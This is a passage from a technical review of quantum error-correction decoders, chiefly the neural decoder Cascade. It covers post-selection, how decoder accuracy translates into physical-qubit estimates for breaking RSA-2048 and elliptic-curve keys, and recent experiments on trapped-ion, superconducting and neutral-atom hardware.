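- **Argument reweighting** makes the errors in the first correction less likely and decodes again, once or twice. It accepts the run if the logical answer stays the same.
- **Forced gap** decodes once more for each logical value, with the opposite value forced, and compares the weights of the corrections.
- **Parity push** penalizes the original value instead of forbidding it, and accepts the run only if every repeat returns the original answer.

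Wills and colleagues compare three methods on the 72-qubit code at p = 0.1%, with 1% of runs discarded. The whole block's error rate per cycle is about 10⁻⁵ with cluster scores, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with argument reweighting, and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ with forced gap. The methods used different underlying decoders, which also affects these figures. Discarding more than 1% of runs hardly improves forced gap's results, because its repeat runs often find no solution and it accepts those cases by default. Parity push can reject them. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it produced two to three times fewer errors than forced gap when both discarded more than 1% of runs.

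With such methods, a less accurate decoder can roughly match Cascade's accuracy if it is allowed to discard runs. Xie, Yoshioka and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Efficient, and Generic Post-Selection Decoding for qLDPC Codes*, applied argument reweighting to Relay-BP on the Gross code at p = 0.1%. Discarding about one run in 550,000 reduced the failure rate over 12 cycles from 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. On the same basis, Cascade's failure rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ without discarding any runs.

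Cascade's confidence comes with its answer and needs no extra computation, whereas parity push needs 12 more decoding runs for a code with 12 logical qubits. But nobody has compared Cascade's confidence with these newer scores on the same code, at the same noise level and with errors counted in the same way, so it isn't clear whether it is better. On surface codes, a network's confidence isn't always the better choice. Dentelski's graph neural network beat correlated matching at distance 5 but lost to it at distances 7 and 9.

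### The price of discarding in every cycle

Gu and colleagues report that discarding 0.5% of runs per cycle can reduce the 72-qubit code's logical error rate by up to a factor of 100. The losses compound over successive cycles. If each cycle independently has a 0.5% chance of being rejected, the fraction of runs that survive n cycles is 0.995ⁿ.

| Cycles | Runs that survive | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
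| 6 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 12 | 94% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 6 × 10²¹ |

Stopping a run as soon as it looks doubtful saves some of the time spent on discarded runs. Getting one successful 1,000-cycle run would take about 150,000 cycles in total if every attempt ran to the end, but about 30,000 if each failed attempt stopped at the first rejection. Lee, English and Bartlett tested early stopping with cluster scores on the Gross code and found a constant rejection rate per cycle for runs of 6 to 24 cycles, as the formula assumes. Cascade decodes whole blocks, so it can't stop partway through one.

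For a computation with N steps to have a reasonable chance of finishing, the rejection rate per step can't be much more than 1/N. At 1/N, about 37% of runs finish without a rejection. The very low rejection rate that Xie and colleagues achieved on the Gross code would allow about 6.6 million cycles for one block, if it stayed constant. Over that many cycles, the chance of an undetected logical error would be about 1%, compared with about 11% without selection. With 100 blocks running together, the limit would fall to about 66,000 cycles. Large algorithms run for far longer, and restarting them after every doubtful cycle isn't practical.

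Post-selection therefore works best on short preparations that the computer can retry separately. Suppose a distillation protocol needs 15 input states, each takes 12 cycles to prepare, and the computer rejects 0.5% of the states per cycle. Replacing only the rejected states takes about 16 preparations on average, while restarting all 15 whenever one is rejected takes about 37.

A long computation can still benefit from discarding doubtful results if it is built from parts that can be rejected before they are used. In *Scalable Postselection of Quantum Resources*, Staples, Fu and Thompson (2026) propose preparing parts of a circuit in advance and using only those with high decoder confidence. They score each part by its "partial gap", which estimates how reliable the part will be once the computation has used it. For logical gates performed by teleportation through prepared states, they found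 that this selection reduced the overhead per gate by a factor of four at the same logical error rate.

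## Converting lower error rates into qubit counts

Gu and colleagues conclude from Cascade's error rates that useful quantum computers may need far fewer qubits than previously estimated. In their main example, the surface code, Cascade makes about one error in 10⁹ cycles at distance 15, while plain matching needs distance 19 to reach the same rate. The reduction in qubits for a whole machine depends on which decoder the earlier estimates assumed and how many of the machine's qubits only store data.

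### From an algorithm to a number of qubits

The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, an encryption standard that a quantum computer could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that this would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week in the 2025 paper *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits, a physical error rate of 0.1%, a 1-microsecond cycle and a 10-microsecond reaction time. The reduction came mainly from more compact arithmetic, denser storage for idle logical qubits and magic states that take fewer resources to produce, not from a better decoder.

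The 2025 estimate shows how the conversion works:

1. **Count the work.** One attempt uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits for about 12 hours. At a million cycles per second, that is 6.9 × 10¹³ logical-qubit cycles.
2. **Set the tolerable error rate.** With P_L = 10⁻¹⁵, about 93% of attempts finish without a logical error.
3. **Find the distance.** Gidney's error curve for the surface code reaches 10⁻¹⁵ at distance 25.
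4. **Count the qubits.** Each logical qubit in active use takes 2(d + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits. This is slightly more than 2d² − 1 because it leaves some space between neighbors.

The decoder matters in the third step. P_L falls exponentially as the code distance grows, while the number of qubits grows with the square of the distance, so even a large gain in accuracy saves a modest number of qubits. If the suppression factor Λ is 10, a decoder that makes a tenth as many errors lowers the required distance by two. Reducing the distance from 25 to 23 saves 15% of the qubits.

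### How much of the 40% remains

A logical qubit takes 721 physical qubits at distance 19 and 449 at distance 15, which is 38% fewer. Gu and colleagues round this to 40%. The reduction is relative to plain matching, and correlated matching comes much closer to Cascade.

Gu and colleagues don't give the distance at which correlated matching reaches 10⁻⁹, but their fits allow an estimate. Working back from the two known points gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per cycle at distance 7 for plain matching and about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Cascade. If correlated matching's error rate at distance 7 lies between these, its rate at distance 15 is between 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, just above the target. Rounding up to distance 17 gives 577 qubits, so Cascade would save 22%. Most of that saving comes from the rounding, and for a slightly different target both decoders might need the same distance. Without rounding,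 correlated matching would need a distance of 15.3 to 16.4, and Cascade would save 4% to 16%.

The starting point matters less for stricter targets. The required distance then scales as 1/ln Λ, and the number of qubits as 1/(ln Λ)².

| Decoder | Λ at p = 0.2% | Qubits needed for very strict targets, relative to MWPM |
|---|---|---|
| MWPM | 5.0 | 100% |
| Correlated MWPM | 7.8 | 61% |
| Cascade | 8.4 | 57% |
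| Tesseract | 9.1 | 53% |

Correlated matching therefore provides about nine-tenths of Cascade's saving. Switching from correlated matching to Cascade would save another 7%, and a decoder as accurate as Tesseract would save 7% more.

Gu and colleagues also argue that the advantage grows as the target error rate gets stricter. It does in absolute terms, since the same fits give a difference of about 600 physical qubits per logical qubit for a target of 10⁻¹², up from 272. But the percentage saving over plain matching barely changes, from 38% to 39%.

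These figures are all for p = 0.2%, while most resource estimates assume 0.1%. Every decoder has a higher Λ at lower noise, so the differences between them matter less. If halving p doubles each Λ, as the standard formula predicts, Cascade's long-run qubit saving falls from 43% to 33% against plain matching and from 7% to 5% against correlated matching. The waterfall could make Cascade's Λ rise faster than that, but it could do the same for correlated matching. Gu and colleagues report fits across distances only at 0.2%.

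The corresponding figure for Rapids is larger because the baseline is weaker. Jin and colleagues calculate that union-find would need about distance 31 to match Rapids at distance 19. Rapids would therefore use 721 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,921, a saving of 62%. Union-find is a fair baseline for live decoding, but a poor one for judging published qubit counts if these already assume matching. Plain matching, with a Λ of 3.5, would need about distance 23, or 1,057 qubits, to match Rapids' nearly tenfold lower error rate. The saving would then be 32%, and smaller still against correlated matching.

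### Can RSA-2048 fall below 600,000 qubits?

Taking 40% off Gidney's total would bring it from under a million qubits to under 600,000. This estimate holds only if Gidney's code distances are based on the accuracy of plain matching and every part of the machine shrinks by the same percentage.

The first condition is roughly true. Gidney doesn't name a decoder when calculating the physical resources needed, but uses an error curve from earlier work on the storage scheme, with a "suppression gain" rounded to 3.5. This is most likely the factor by which errors fall for each unit of distance, which would make Λ about 12. Older projections, including Gidney and Ekerå's, assume the usual value of about 10. Doubling the measured values at p = 0.2% gives a Λ of 10 for plain matching and 15.6 for correlated matching, so the 2025 estimate lies between the two, somewhat closer to plain matching. Gidney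 chose 3.5 over a more favorable 4 out of concern that the projected resource requirements were too optimistic.

Cascade's results suggest that a better decoder could cut the number of physical qubits in an active logical qubit by 28%. Halving the physical error rate p to 0.1% should lower Cascade's logical error rate at distance 15 by a factor of 2⁸, from 10⁻⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻¹². Each increase of two in distance then divides that rate by a Λ of 16.8, so it falls just below 10⁻¹⁵ at distance 21. An active logical qubit would then take 968 physical qubits instead of 1,352. By the same method, correlated matching would need a distance between 21 and about 22. Cascade's margin over correlated matching is thin, because Gu and colleagues count only logical bit flips, and adding phase flips would push Cascade's required distance slightly above 21 too.

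The second condition is more doubtful, because only part of Gidney's machine consists of ordinary surface-code patches.

| Part of the machine | Qubits at distance 25 | Qubits at distance 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense storage for 1,280 idle logical qubits | 550,400 | 394,000 to 550,400 |
| 131 active logical qubits | 177,112 | 126,808 |
| Magic-state factories and workspace | 170,352 | 121,968 |
| Total | 897,864 | 643,000 to 799,000 |

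The dense storage holds 61% of the qubits. It uses "yoked" surface codes, which add parity checks across groups of patches so that each patch can be smaller. An idle logical qubit stored this way takes only 430 physical qubits. The lower figure in the table assumes that the storage shrinks by the same 28% as the other parts, and the higher figure assumes that it doesn't shrink. A more accurate decoder should allow smaller patches here too, but finding out how much smaller would require simulating the patches and the extra checks together. Gidney hasn't yet simulated this storage under realistic workloads, and rounds the total up to a million partly to allow for problems with it.

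Reducing the code distance from 25 to 21 would make each factory smaller and slightly faster. A factory turns eight T states, the usual magic states, into one that can perform a Toffoli gate, a three-qubit operation that accounts for most of the resources the algorithm uses. It covers 12 patches, which contain 16,224 qubits at distance 25 and 11,616 at distance 21. Making a T state takes about 30,000 qubit-cycles (qubits multiplied by cycles), a figure that depends mainly on physical noise and on how often the first checks reject the state. Preparing eight of them would therefore take about 21 cycles in the smaller factory, up from 15. But the six layers of logical operations that follow take 2d/3 cycles each, where d is the code distance, so they would take 84 cycles instead of 100. The total would fall from about 115 cycles to about 105.

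The calculation above assumes that Cascade is as accurate during logical operations as it is on the fixed blocks on which Gu and colleagues trained and tested it. In this design, logical operations use lattice surgery, which temporarily joins neighboring patches to measure a joint property of their logical qubits. The joined patches have a different shape from the fixed blocks and produce different syndromes, so the decoder's accuracy during these operations needs its own analysis.

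A total below 600,000 qubits would require a distance of about 20 in every part of the machine, and storage would have to shrink proportionally. This may be possible if the waterfall makes errors fall faster than the standard formula predicts at p = 0.1%. Present evidence better supports a range of 640,000 to 800,000, and correlated matching could achieve most of the reduction.

### A faster attack on elliptic-curve keys

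The share of qubits that each part of the machine uses depends on the algorithm. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and many other systems. The computation needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 and 70 million. The machine is similar to Gidney's, with yoked storage and the same error rate of 0.1%. Producing the magic states takes about 25,000 qubits, or 5% of the total, so a better decoder could help with most of the rest.

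However, the estimate depends more heavily on decoding speed. Babbush and colleagues assume that the reaction time limits how fast the computation runs. At 10 microseconds per reaction, plus a 50% allowance, 70 million Toffoli gates take about 18 minutes. The single-chip version of Rapids takes 20 microseconds to decode distance 19. Even without counting readout and control, that would lengthen the computation to at least 35 minutes. Gidney's RSA estimate leaves more time for decoding, because its logical operations take 25 microseconds each.

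On slower hardware, magic states can take up most of the machine's qubits. With 100-microsecond cycles, matching the speed of the superconducting design would require 2.5 million qubits for magic states alone, and shrinking the stored logical qubits would barely change the total. Letting the computation run for days instead of minutes can avoid this.

### Estimates with quantum LDPC codes

Gidney sees no way to lower the RSA estimate by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. Estimates based on quantum LDPC codes assume different hardware, with long-range connections or movable qubits. Yoder and colleagues based theirs on the Gross code and the larger two-gross code. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the company Iceberg Quantum, uses a related family called generalized bicycle codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with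 as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for neutral atoms and uses much larger codes, which hold up to 1,480 logical qubits in one block.

| Estimate | Task | Physical qubits | Decoder behind the error rates | Extrapolation to low error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoder and colleagues | simulating a 10 × 10 grid of quantum magnets | 8,138 | Relay-BP | curve fitted to the share of failures for each number of faults |
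| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 in a month | 94,000 | exact search for the most likely error | slope of about d/2 + 0.5 |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic-curve key | 9,739 to about 26,000 | BP with a localized form of OSD | slope of d/2 for the larger codes |

None of the three uses the standard surface-code error formula for its main codes, so Gu and colleagues' criticism of distance-based estimates only partly applies to them. A more accurate decoder would also affect each of them differently.

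### The bicycle codes: operations cost more than memory

Yoder and colleagues' estimates already allow for failures above the minimum weight, though their curve is far too optimistic for the two-gross code at low noise. For the Gross code, logical measurements limit the machine more than memory does. At p = 0.1%, an idle block fails about once in 600 million cycles. Measuring a logical property within one block takes 15 cycles and fails about once in 100,000 attempts, which is about 400 times the risk of idling for that long. A measurement across two blocks takes the same time and fails about once in 500 attempts.

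With 5,000 physical qubits at this noise level, the Gross-code machine would have 121 logical qubits but could perform only about 14 T gates before its chance of failure reached one-third. Making the memory 17 times more reliable would barely help such a machine, though the same gain in the measurements between blocks would help a great deal. Yoder and colleagues suspect that the decoder partly causes the high error rate of these measurements. The links between blocks contain checks on just two qubits, and Relay-BP may have trouble choosing between two equivalent errors, as plain BP does with the symmetric qubits a and b. A neural decoder might do better, but the links break the regular layout that Cascade relies on.

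For the two-gross code, Yoder and colleagues assumed error rates for these measurements without simulating them, including 10⁻⁹ for a measurement between blocks. Idle errors are negligible by comparison in their calculation, but a later estimate for Relay-BP is much higher, at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ failures per idle cycle. At that rate, a block that waits for 27 cycles while two others complete a measurement would fail with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A machine with 50,000 physical qubits has 64 blocks, so the waiting blocks together could cause more failures than the measurement itself. A more accurate memory decoder would be valuable in this case.

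The logical operations also add qubits. A Gross-code module needs 90 qubits for logical measurements and 22 for each link, on top of the 288 in the code, and it reserves one of its 12 logical qubits as a helper. Each usable logical qubit therefore takes about 36 physical qubits instead of 24, or about 70 instead of 48 in the two-gross code. A better decoder lowers the qubit count only when it makes the smaller code good enough for the task, and the count then falls by about half. With the surface code, the count falls gradually as the decoder improves.

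Yoder and colleagues report that their design provides about ten times as many logical qubits as a surface-code machine of the same size. Their surface-code baseline comes from a 2022 estimate that also assumes a Λ of about 10. A surface-code machine with a better decoder might need up to a third fewer qubits, which would shrink the advantage to about sevenfold.

### Pinnacle: a decoder that can't yet run live

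Webster and colleagues reduce the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to 94,000, assuming the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time as Gidney. Their main code holds 16 logical qubits in 510 data qubits at distance 24. Including measurement qubits, memory uses 64 physical qubits per logical qubit, and the blocks that perform logical operations use about 101. Around 75,000 of the machine's qubits are used for memory.

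They fit the error rate per logical qubit with

P = (A/k) × (p/B)^(d/2 + C),

where k is the number of logical qubits in a block. Here P covers a logical cycle, which is 26 ordinary cycles for this code. For logical measurements, the fit gives A = 6.2, B = 1.58% and C = 0.47. At distance 24 and p = 0.1%, the result is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, comfortably below their target of 10⁻¹⁴. However, the simulations of logical measurements cover only distances 4, 6 and 10, so the figure for distance 24 is a long extrapolation.

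The error rates also depend on an optimization program that finds the single most likely set of errors. Webster and colleagues chose it because it corrects every set of fewer than d/2 faults and avoids the error floors of BP. They leave a fast decoder to future work. Babbush and colleagues criticize the design for lacking one and for requiring each qubit to connect to ten others, some far away. They consider half a million qubits on a flat chip the better-understood path, and probably the more feasible one.

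A fast decoder could make about 25 times as many errors as the exact search and still meet the target error rate. A decoder with a loss of accuracy like Relay-BP's on the Gross code, a factor of about 17, would narrowly meet the target, but one with a loss like BP+OSD's would miss it by a wide margin. If the next code in the family follows the pattern that Webster and colleagues conjecture, it has 1,022 data qubits and 18 logical qubits, and would need nearly 80% more physical qubits per logical qubit for memory.

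A better decoder is unlikely to lower the count, because the next smaller code has distance 16 and an error rate of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, about 3,000 times the target. The exact search ignores correlations between bit and phase flips, so a decoder that used them could beat it, but is unlikely to do so by that much. A decoder like Cascade would be a way to achieve Pinnacle's published number.

### Neutral atoms: a cautious slope

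Cain and colleagues reach the lowest totals because their codes store about 30 logical qubits per 100 data qubits, compared with 8 for the Gross code. They also use the same extra qubits to measure the two types of check one after the other, so their totals include only half the usual number of measurement qubits. Their smallest machine, with 9,739 qubits, could attack an elliptic-curve key, though slowly. With 1-millisecond cycles, a design with about 26,000 qubits could attack the key in 10 days and one with about 102,000 could factor an RSA-2048 number in 97 days, if many logical operations can run in parallel as they assume.

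In Cain and colleagues' simulations, the error rates of the two larger memory codes, with distances of up to 20 and 24, fell faster than the power d/2. One would expect this in a waterfall, and it independently supports Gu and colleagues' prediction that the effect also appears in large codes of this type. Cain and colleagues nevertheless extend the curve below the lowest noise level they could simulate with a slope of only d/2, "to be conservative". At p = 0.1%, this gives the largest code a failure rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per cycle for the whole block, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit.

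That choice is much safer than extending the steep slope, but it doesn't guarantee a conservative result. The distances are upper bounds, and the decoder may have weaknesses like those of BP+OSD on the Gross code. Either could make the curve shallower than d/2 at low noise.

The researchers use the memory's error rate as an approximation for the whole machine's. In their simulations, the logical operations had error rates within a factor of ten of those of the codes that perform the computation. The extra qubits for these operations make up 10% to 20% of the qubits in each of the two smaller designs.

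A more accurate decoder would save few qubits here, since the memory must hold at least 1,200 logical qubits. It would mainly allow the hardware to have a higher physical error rate. With the largest memory code, the elliptic-curve attack requires a physical error rate of 0.093%. At a slope of 12, a decoder that made ten times fewer errors would let the same machine work with a physical error rate of about 0.113%.

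## Moving from simulation to working machines

Gu and colleagues tested Cascade on simulated memories in which errors are independent and every operation has the same error rate. On a working machine, error rates differ between qubits and drift over time, and qubits leave the two states that hold information. Logical gates also spread errors from one code block to another, and the decoder has to exchange data with the control electronics. Quantinuum ran the closest experimental test in October 2026, using a network with nearly the same design on data from Helios, its trapped-ion processor.

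### Noise that differs from the training data

A trained decoder's weights reflect how often each kind of error occurred in its training data. Suppose two gate errors or two misread measurements could produce the same syndrome, and there are twice as many ways for gate errors to produce it. Under uniform noise, the gate explanation is twice as likely. If measurements fail five times as often as gates, as in the SI1000 model, the measurement explanation becomes 25/2 = 12.5 times as likely. A network trained on uniform noise would still choose the gate explanation and be wrong about 93% of the time for this syndrome.

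If all error rates double together, the relative likelihood of these two explanations doesn't change. Cascade's success at noise levels far below the one used in training is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a different mix of errors. In the Sycamore tests by Yan, Li and Du, a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on data from a real chip.

Drift makes this harder because a noise model can go out of date during a computation. Operators can update a matching or belief-propagation decoder by entering new error probabilities, but Cascade receives only detection events, so adapting it would take further training. *Neural Decoders for Universal Quantum Algorithms* (Bonilla Ataides, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Cascade's four authors, presents a network that also takes a short description of the noise as input.

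Cascade also applies the same weights everywhere, so on the torus of the Gross code it can't learn that one particular qubit is worse than the others, no matter how much data from the machine it trains on.

### Leakage and lost atoms

A physical qubit uses two of the many energy levels of an atom or circuit, and leakage moves it to a different level. On Helios, each barium ion has six nearby levels it can leak into, and it can stay there for many operations. Gates that involve a leaked ion cause errors on the other ions in those gates, so one leak can produce a series of detection events. A decoder trained on independent errors treats the series as several separate faults and may identify the wrong ones.

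Leakage can also hurt decoders that don't use neural networks. In the trapped-ion simulations of *Probing the real-time decoding accuracy bounds in trapped ion architectures*, leakage made Relay-BP unreliable unless the hardware reduced the leakage, while Tesseract kept its advantage over faster decoders.

Quantinuum reduced leakage in two ways. Lasers pumped leaked ions back into the qubit levels, which cut the leaked population 6.5-fold without lengthening the circuit. The measurement circuit also regularly swapped data qubits with measurement qubits, so that each ion was eventually reset. Adding the laser pumping to the swapping lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. A returned ion may still hold the wrong value, but a decoder can handle that as an ordinary error.

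Neutral atoms can disappear altogether, so Bonilla Ataides and colleagues gave their network a third possible measurement result, "lost", alongside 0 and 1. They trained it on simulations that approximate loss by randomizing the lost atom's state, which takes little compute, then tested it on simulations that remove the atom and skip its later gates. Knowing which atoms were lost reduced logical errors, and helped more when loss made up a larger share of the noise. The approximation works partly because their circuits regularly transfer the logical state to fresh atoms, so errors from an unnoticed loss have little time to spread.

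### Color codes on Helios

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored logical states on Helios for 20 cycles in color codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, using 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits respectively. They compared two neural networks with Tesseract and with Frontier, an algorithm that works through the circuit while keeping only the most promising partial explanations. The last column comes from 3.84 million runs on Quantinuum's emulator, a detailed simulation of the machine.

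| Decoder | Failures at d = 3 (15,840 runs) | Failures at d = 5 (21,600 runs) | Failures at d = 7 (29,000 runs) | Fitted Λ | Emulated error rate at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 178 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Frontier | 166 | 18 | 3 | 11 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Convolutional network | 171 | 37 | 3 | 7 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Transformer | 172 | 29 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Three failures at distance 7 correspond to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ logical errors per cycle, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 9 × 10⁻⁶. Three failures are too few to rank the decoders. The difference between Λ values of 12 and 7 comes almost entirely from distance 5, where the convolutional network failed about twice as often as Tesseract. Calculated from distances 3 and 7 alone, Λ is about 10 for both decoders.

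The differences are clearer in the emulator results. The convolutional network made 2% more errors than Tesseract at distance 3, 38% more at distance 5, and 2.4 times as many at distance 7. The networks come close to Frontier but fall further behind Tesseract as the code distance increases. This may be partly because the distance-7 convolutional networks were trained on fewer examples than most of the distance-5 ones.

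Lavasani and colleagues trained both networks only on emulator data, with the noise increased fourfold to produce more errors. At the emulator's error rates, the convolutional network would be expected to fail about 25 times at distance 5, but it failed 37 times. Tesseract would be expected to fail 18 times and failed 17. The network may have learned details of the emulator that don't match the machine, but with this many comparisons the excess could also be chance. Fine-tuning on data from the machine might help, although ion traps produce data slowly. The whole experiment yielded 66,440 runs, while each convolutional network trained on at least 170 million simulated ones.

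The convolutional network closely resembles Cascade. Lavasani and colleagues cite Cascade among the work that motivated their network, and its blocks have the same structure, including the fourfold bottleneck and the scaling factor of 1/√(2L). The Quantinuum team adapted the input to the color code's triangular layout, trained separate networks for different logical measurements, and started training on short experiments instead of at low noise. Their transformer doesn't assume that every position behaves alike, because ion transport, crosstalk and gate errors can vary across the trap. On the emulator at distance 7, it made about 10% fewer errors than the convolutional network.

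The team decoded all the data after the experiment. In timing tests, they fed the networks one cycle at a time, as a live system would. The convolutional network stored its intermediate results and recalculated only those that the new cycle affected. On an H100 graphics processor, it took 0.26 to 0.52 milliseconds per cycle, depending on the code distance, and the transformer took 0.22 to 0.35. Both networks process cycles about ten times faster than Helios produces them, but these times include only computation on the processor, not the link to the control system.

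Detection events in the syndromes correlated only with events in the same or adjacent cycles, so the noise showed no sign of significant long-lasting correlations. Early in the experiment, some checks registered too many events in particular cycles. The team traced this to a mistake in the software that tracks each qubit's phase, and fixed it.

### Live decoding on a superconducting chip

The experiment in *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (May 2026) did decode live, but with a much smaller network and code. It used 17 qubits of a 66-qubit superconducting chip to store one logical qubit at distance 3. A recurrent network with a memory of 32 numbers ran on a programmable chip inside the control electronics. The researchers trained it on simulated data and then fine-tuned it on data from the machine.

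The full loop, from the end of the readout pulse to the start of the correction pulse, took 550 nanoseconds of a 1.25-microsecond cycle. Decoding with the neural network took 124 nanoseconds of that, collecting the readout signal 222, other electronics 180, and computing the syndrome and recording the result 24. Even an instantaneous decoder would shorten the loop by less than a quarter. To check the 550-nanosecond figure, the researchers varied the delay before the correction. The logical state survived less well with shorter delays because the decoder's result wasn't ready in time.

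The network had a logical error rate of (6.9 ± 0.2)% per cycle, compared with (7.2 ± 0.2)% for offline matching. The difference is too small to show that the network is better. The network also performed about as well as matching when the researchers deliberately added errors on one data qubit. But the chip's two-qubit gates had a median error rate of 1.3%, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy at the low noise levels where Cascade performs best.

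The researchers also tried a non-Clifford rotation, which can turn an uncorrected error into one that software can't track. Applying live corrections before each half of the rotation preserved more of the logical signal than leaving the errors in place. The rotation wasn't fault-tolerant, and the researchers analyzed only runs in which certain check results stayed the same over two cycles.

They estimate that current programmable chips could run this type of network up to about distance 13. The Rapids design reaches distance 19, but only on a model of a chip.

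### From a camera to a graphics processor

Neutral-atom machines read their qubits with a camera, which adds a delay that a faster decoder can't remove. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*, built a link in which a programmable chip processes the image row by row and passes the results directly to a graphics processor. The graphics processor can decode one logical block while the camera reads the next. Their November design uses a recurrent transformer modeled on AlphaQubit 2. For a distance-7 surface code, the delay after the camera's exposure consists of these steps:

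| Step | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Camera readout | 326.7 |
| Image preparation and transfer | 64.9 |
| Buffering and locating the atoms | 3.9 |
| Transfer to the graphics processor | 1.8 |
| Decoding up to six cycles | about 360 |
| Return to the control chip | 1.0 |
| Total | about 760 |

The camera and its image processing take up about half of the total time, while the links between processors take up less than 1%. Camera readout time grows in proportion to the code distance, because a larger block covers more rows of the image. Decoding a longer record all at once adds about 360 microseconds for every six cycles.

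The decoder made fewer errors than plain matching, but Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated syndromes, and its answers reached the control chip without triggering any operation on the atoms. In a complete system, much of the delay could overlap with the movement of atoms, which took 2.57 milliseconds per cycle in a distance-5 experiment they cite. The decoder would then delay the computation only if its answer had not arrived by the time the atoms were ready for an operation that depends on it.

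### Logical gates

A common way to perform a logical CNOT is to apply a physical CNOT between each qubit in one block and its partner in another. If a data qubit in the first block has already flipped, the gate copies the flip to its partner in the second. A decoder that handles each block separately has to treat the copy as a new error and loses the evidence from the first block. Cascade was designed for single memory blocks, so it can't use these correlations between blocks.

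Bonilla Ataides and colleagues built a network with a separate trainable module for each type of logical gate. To decode a new circuit, the software puts the modules together in the order of the circuit's gates. Convolutions combine evidence within a surface-code block, and attention layers track correlations between logical qubits. The team trained the network on random circuits so that it wouldn't need retraining for each algorithm. At distances 3, 5 and 7, the network's error rates approached those of an exact search for the most likely error.

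Decoding one circuit at a time takes about 27 milliseconds per gate, too slow for live use on a neutral-atom machine with millisecond cycles. Processing 256 samples together lowers the average to about 0.1 milliseconds but doesn't give any single answer sooner. For circuits in which errors spread only to neighboring logical qubits, the team built a specialized network that replaces attention with small convolutions and runs up to 1,000 times faster. After training on grids of up to 10 × 10 logical qubits, this network also worked on a 20 × 20 grid.

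Bonilla Ataides and colleagues say a neutral-atom experiment with deep logical circuits has already used these methods, but they didn't test the methods on quantum LDPC codes such as the Gross code. They also warn that the number of training examples needed has been found to grow exponentially with code distance.

Lavasani and colleagues tested logical gates on Helios with random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford operations, measuring the checks after every seven operations. The error rate per operation was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ without encoding, 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3, and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5. They decoded these runs afterwards with Tesseract, so the experiment shows that the gates work but doesn't test neural decoders on them.

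### Codes with hundreds of logical qubits

Cascade's largest blocks hold 12 logical qubits. *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports decoding one code with 148 logical qubits in 1,122 data qubits and another with 580 in 1,152. The second code needs about two data qubits per logical qubit, compared with 12 for the Gross code.

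Their decoder, Triage, estimates the probability of each physical error with a message-passing network. When two equally likely sets of errors explain a syndrome, as with the symmetric qubits a and b, deciding on each error separately can produce a mixture that matches neither set. Cascade avoids this problem by predicting only logical values. Hu and colleagues proved that, for these two codes under a simple noise model, even exact probabilities lead to such mismatches at a rate that falls no faster than p⁴, regardless of code distance.

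Triage therefore applies its first correction, finds the events it leaves unexplained, and decodes again, using the network up to four times in total. For the few runs that still have unexplained events, it assumes that some uncertain errors occurred, updates the syndrome to match, and decodes again. On the 148-qubit code, it can also vary the assumed error rates and use the code's symmetries to restate the problem in a different form.

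At p = 1.5%, Triage made about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per logical qubit per cycle on the 148-qubit code, roughly a fifth as many as BP+OSD. On the 580-qubit code, it made about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a third as many as a decoder that combines belief propagation with an exact search. Running in batches of 64 on a graphics processor, Triage averaged 2.4 milliseconds per run on the smaller code and 12.3 on the larger, compared with 815 and 349 for the other two decoders on ordinary processors. As with Cascade, part of that speedup comes from the hardware and batching. The simulations included errors on data qubits and measurements but no gate faults, so the error rates aren't comparable to Cascade's at p = 0.1%.

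Hu and colleagues also tested the first stage of Triage with wrong noise assumptions. They randomly changed the error probabilities supplied to the decoder, typically by about half, but left the simulated noise unchanged. The network's failure rate for a whole block changed by only 1% to 2%, while the algorithmic decoders failed 1.6 to 2.1 times as often.

This shows that the network is fairly robust to bad calibration data, but not that it can handle drift, because the errors themselves didn't change. Triage's training used a single noise level, which did little to teach the network to use the supplied probabilities. A network that ignored them completely would pass this test perfectly, but it couldn't benefit from accurate new probabilities after the noise had changed. Testing for drift would require training on one noise pattern and decoding another. Hu and colleagues name circuit-level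 noise and experimental data as the next steps.

### Whether slow machines need a neural decoder

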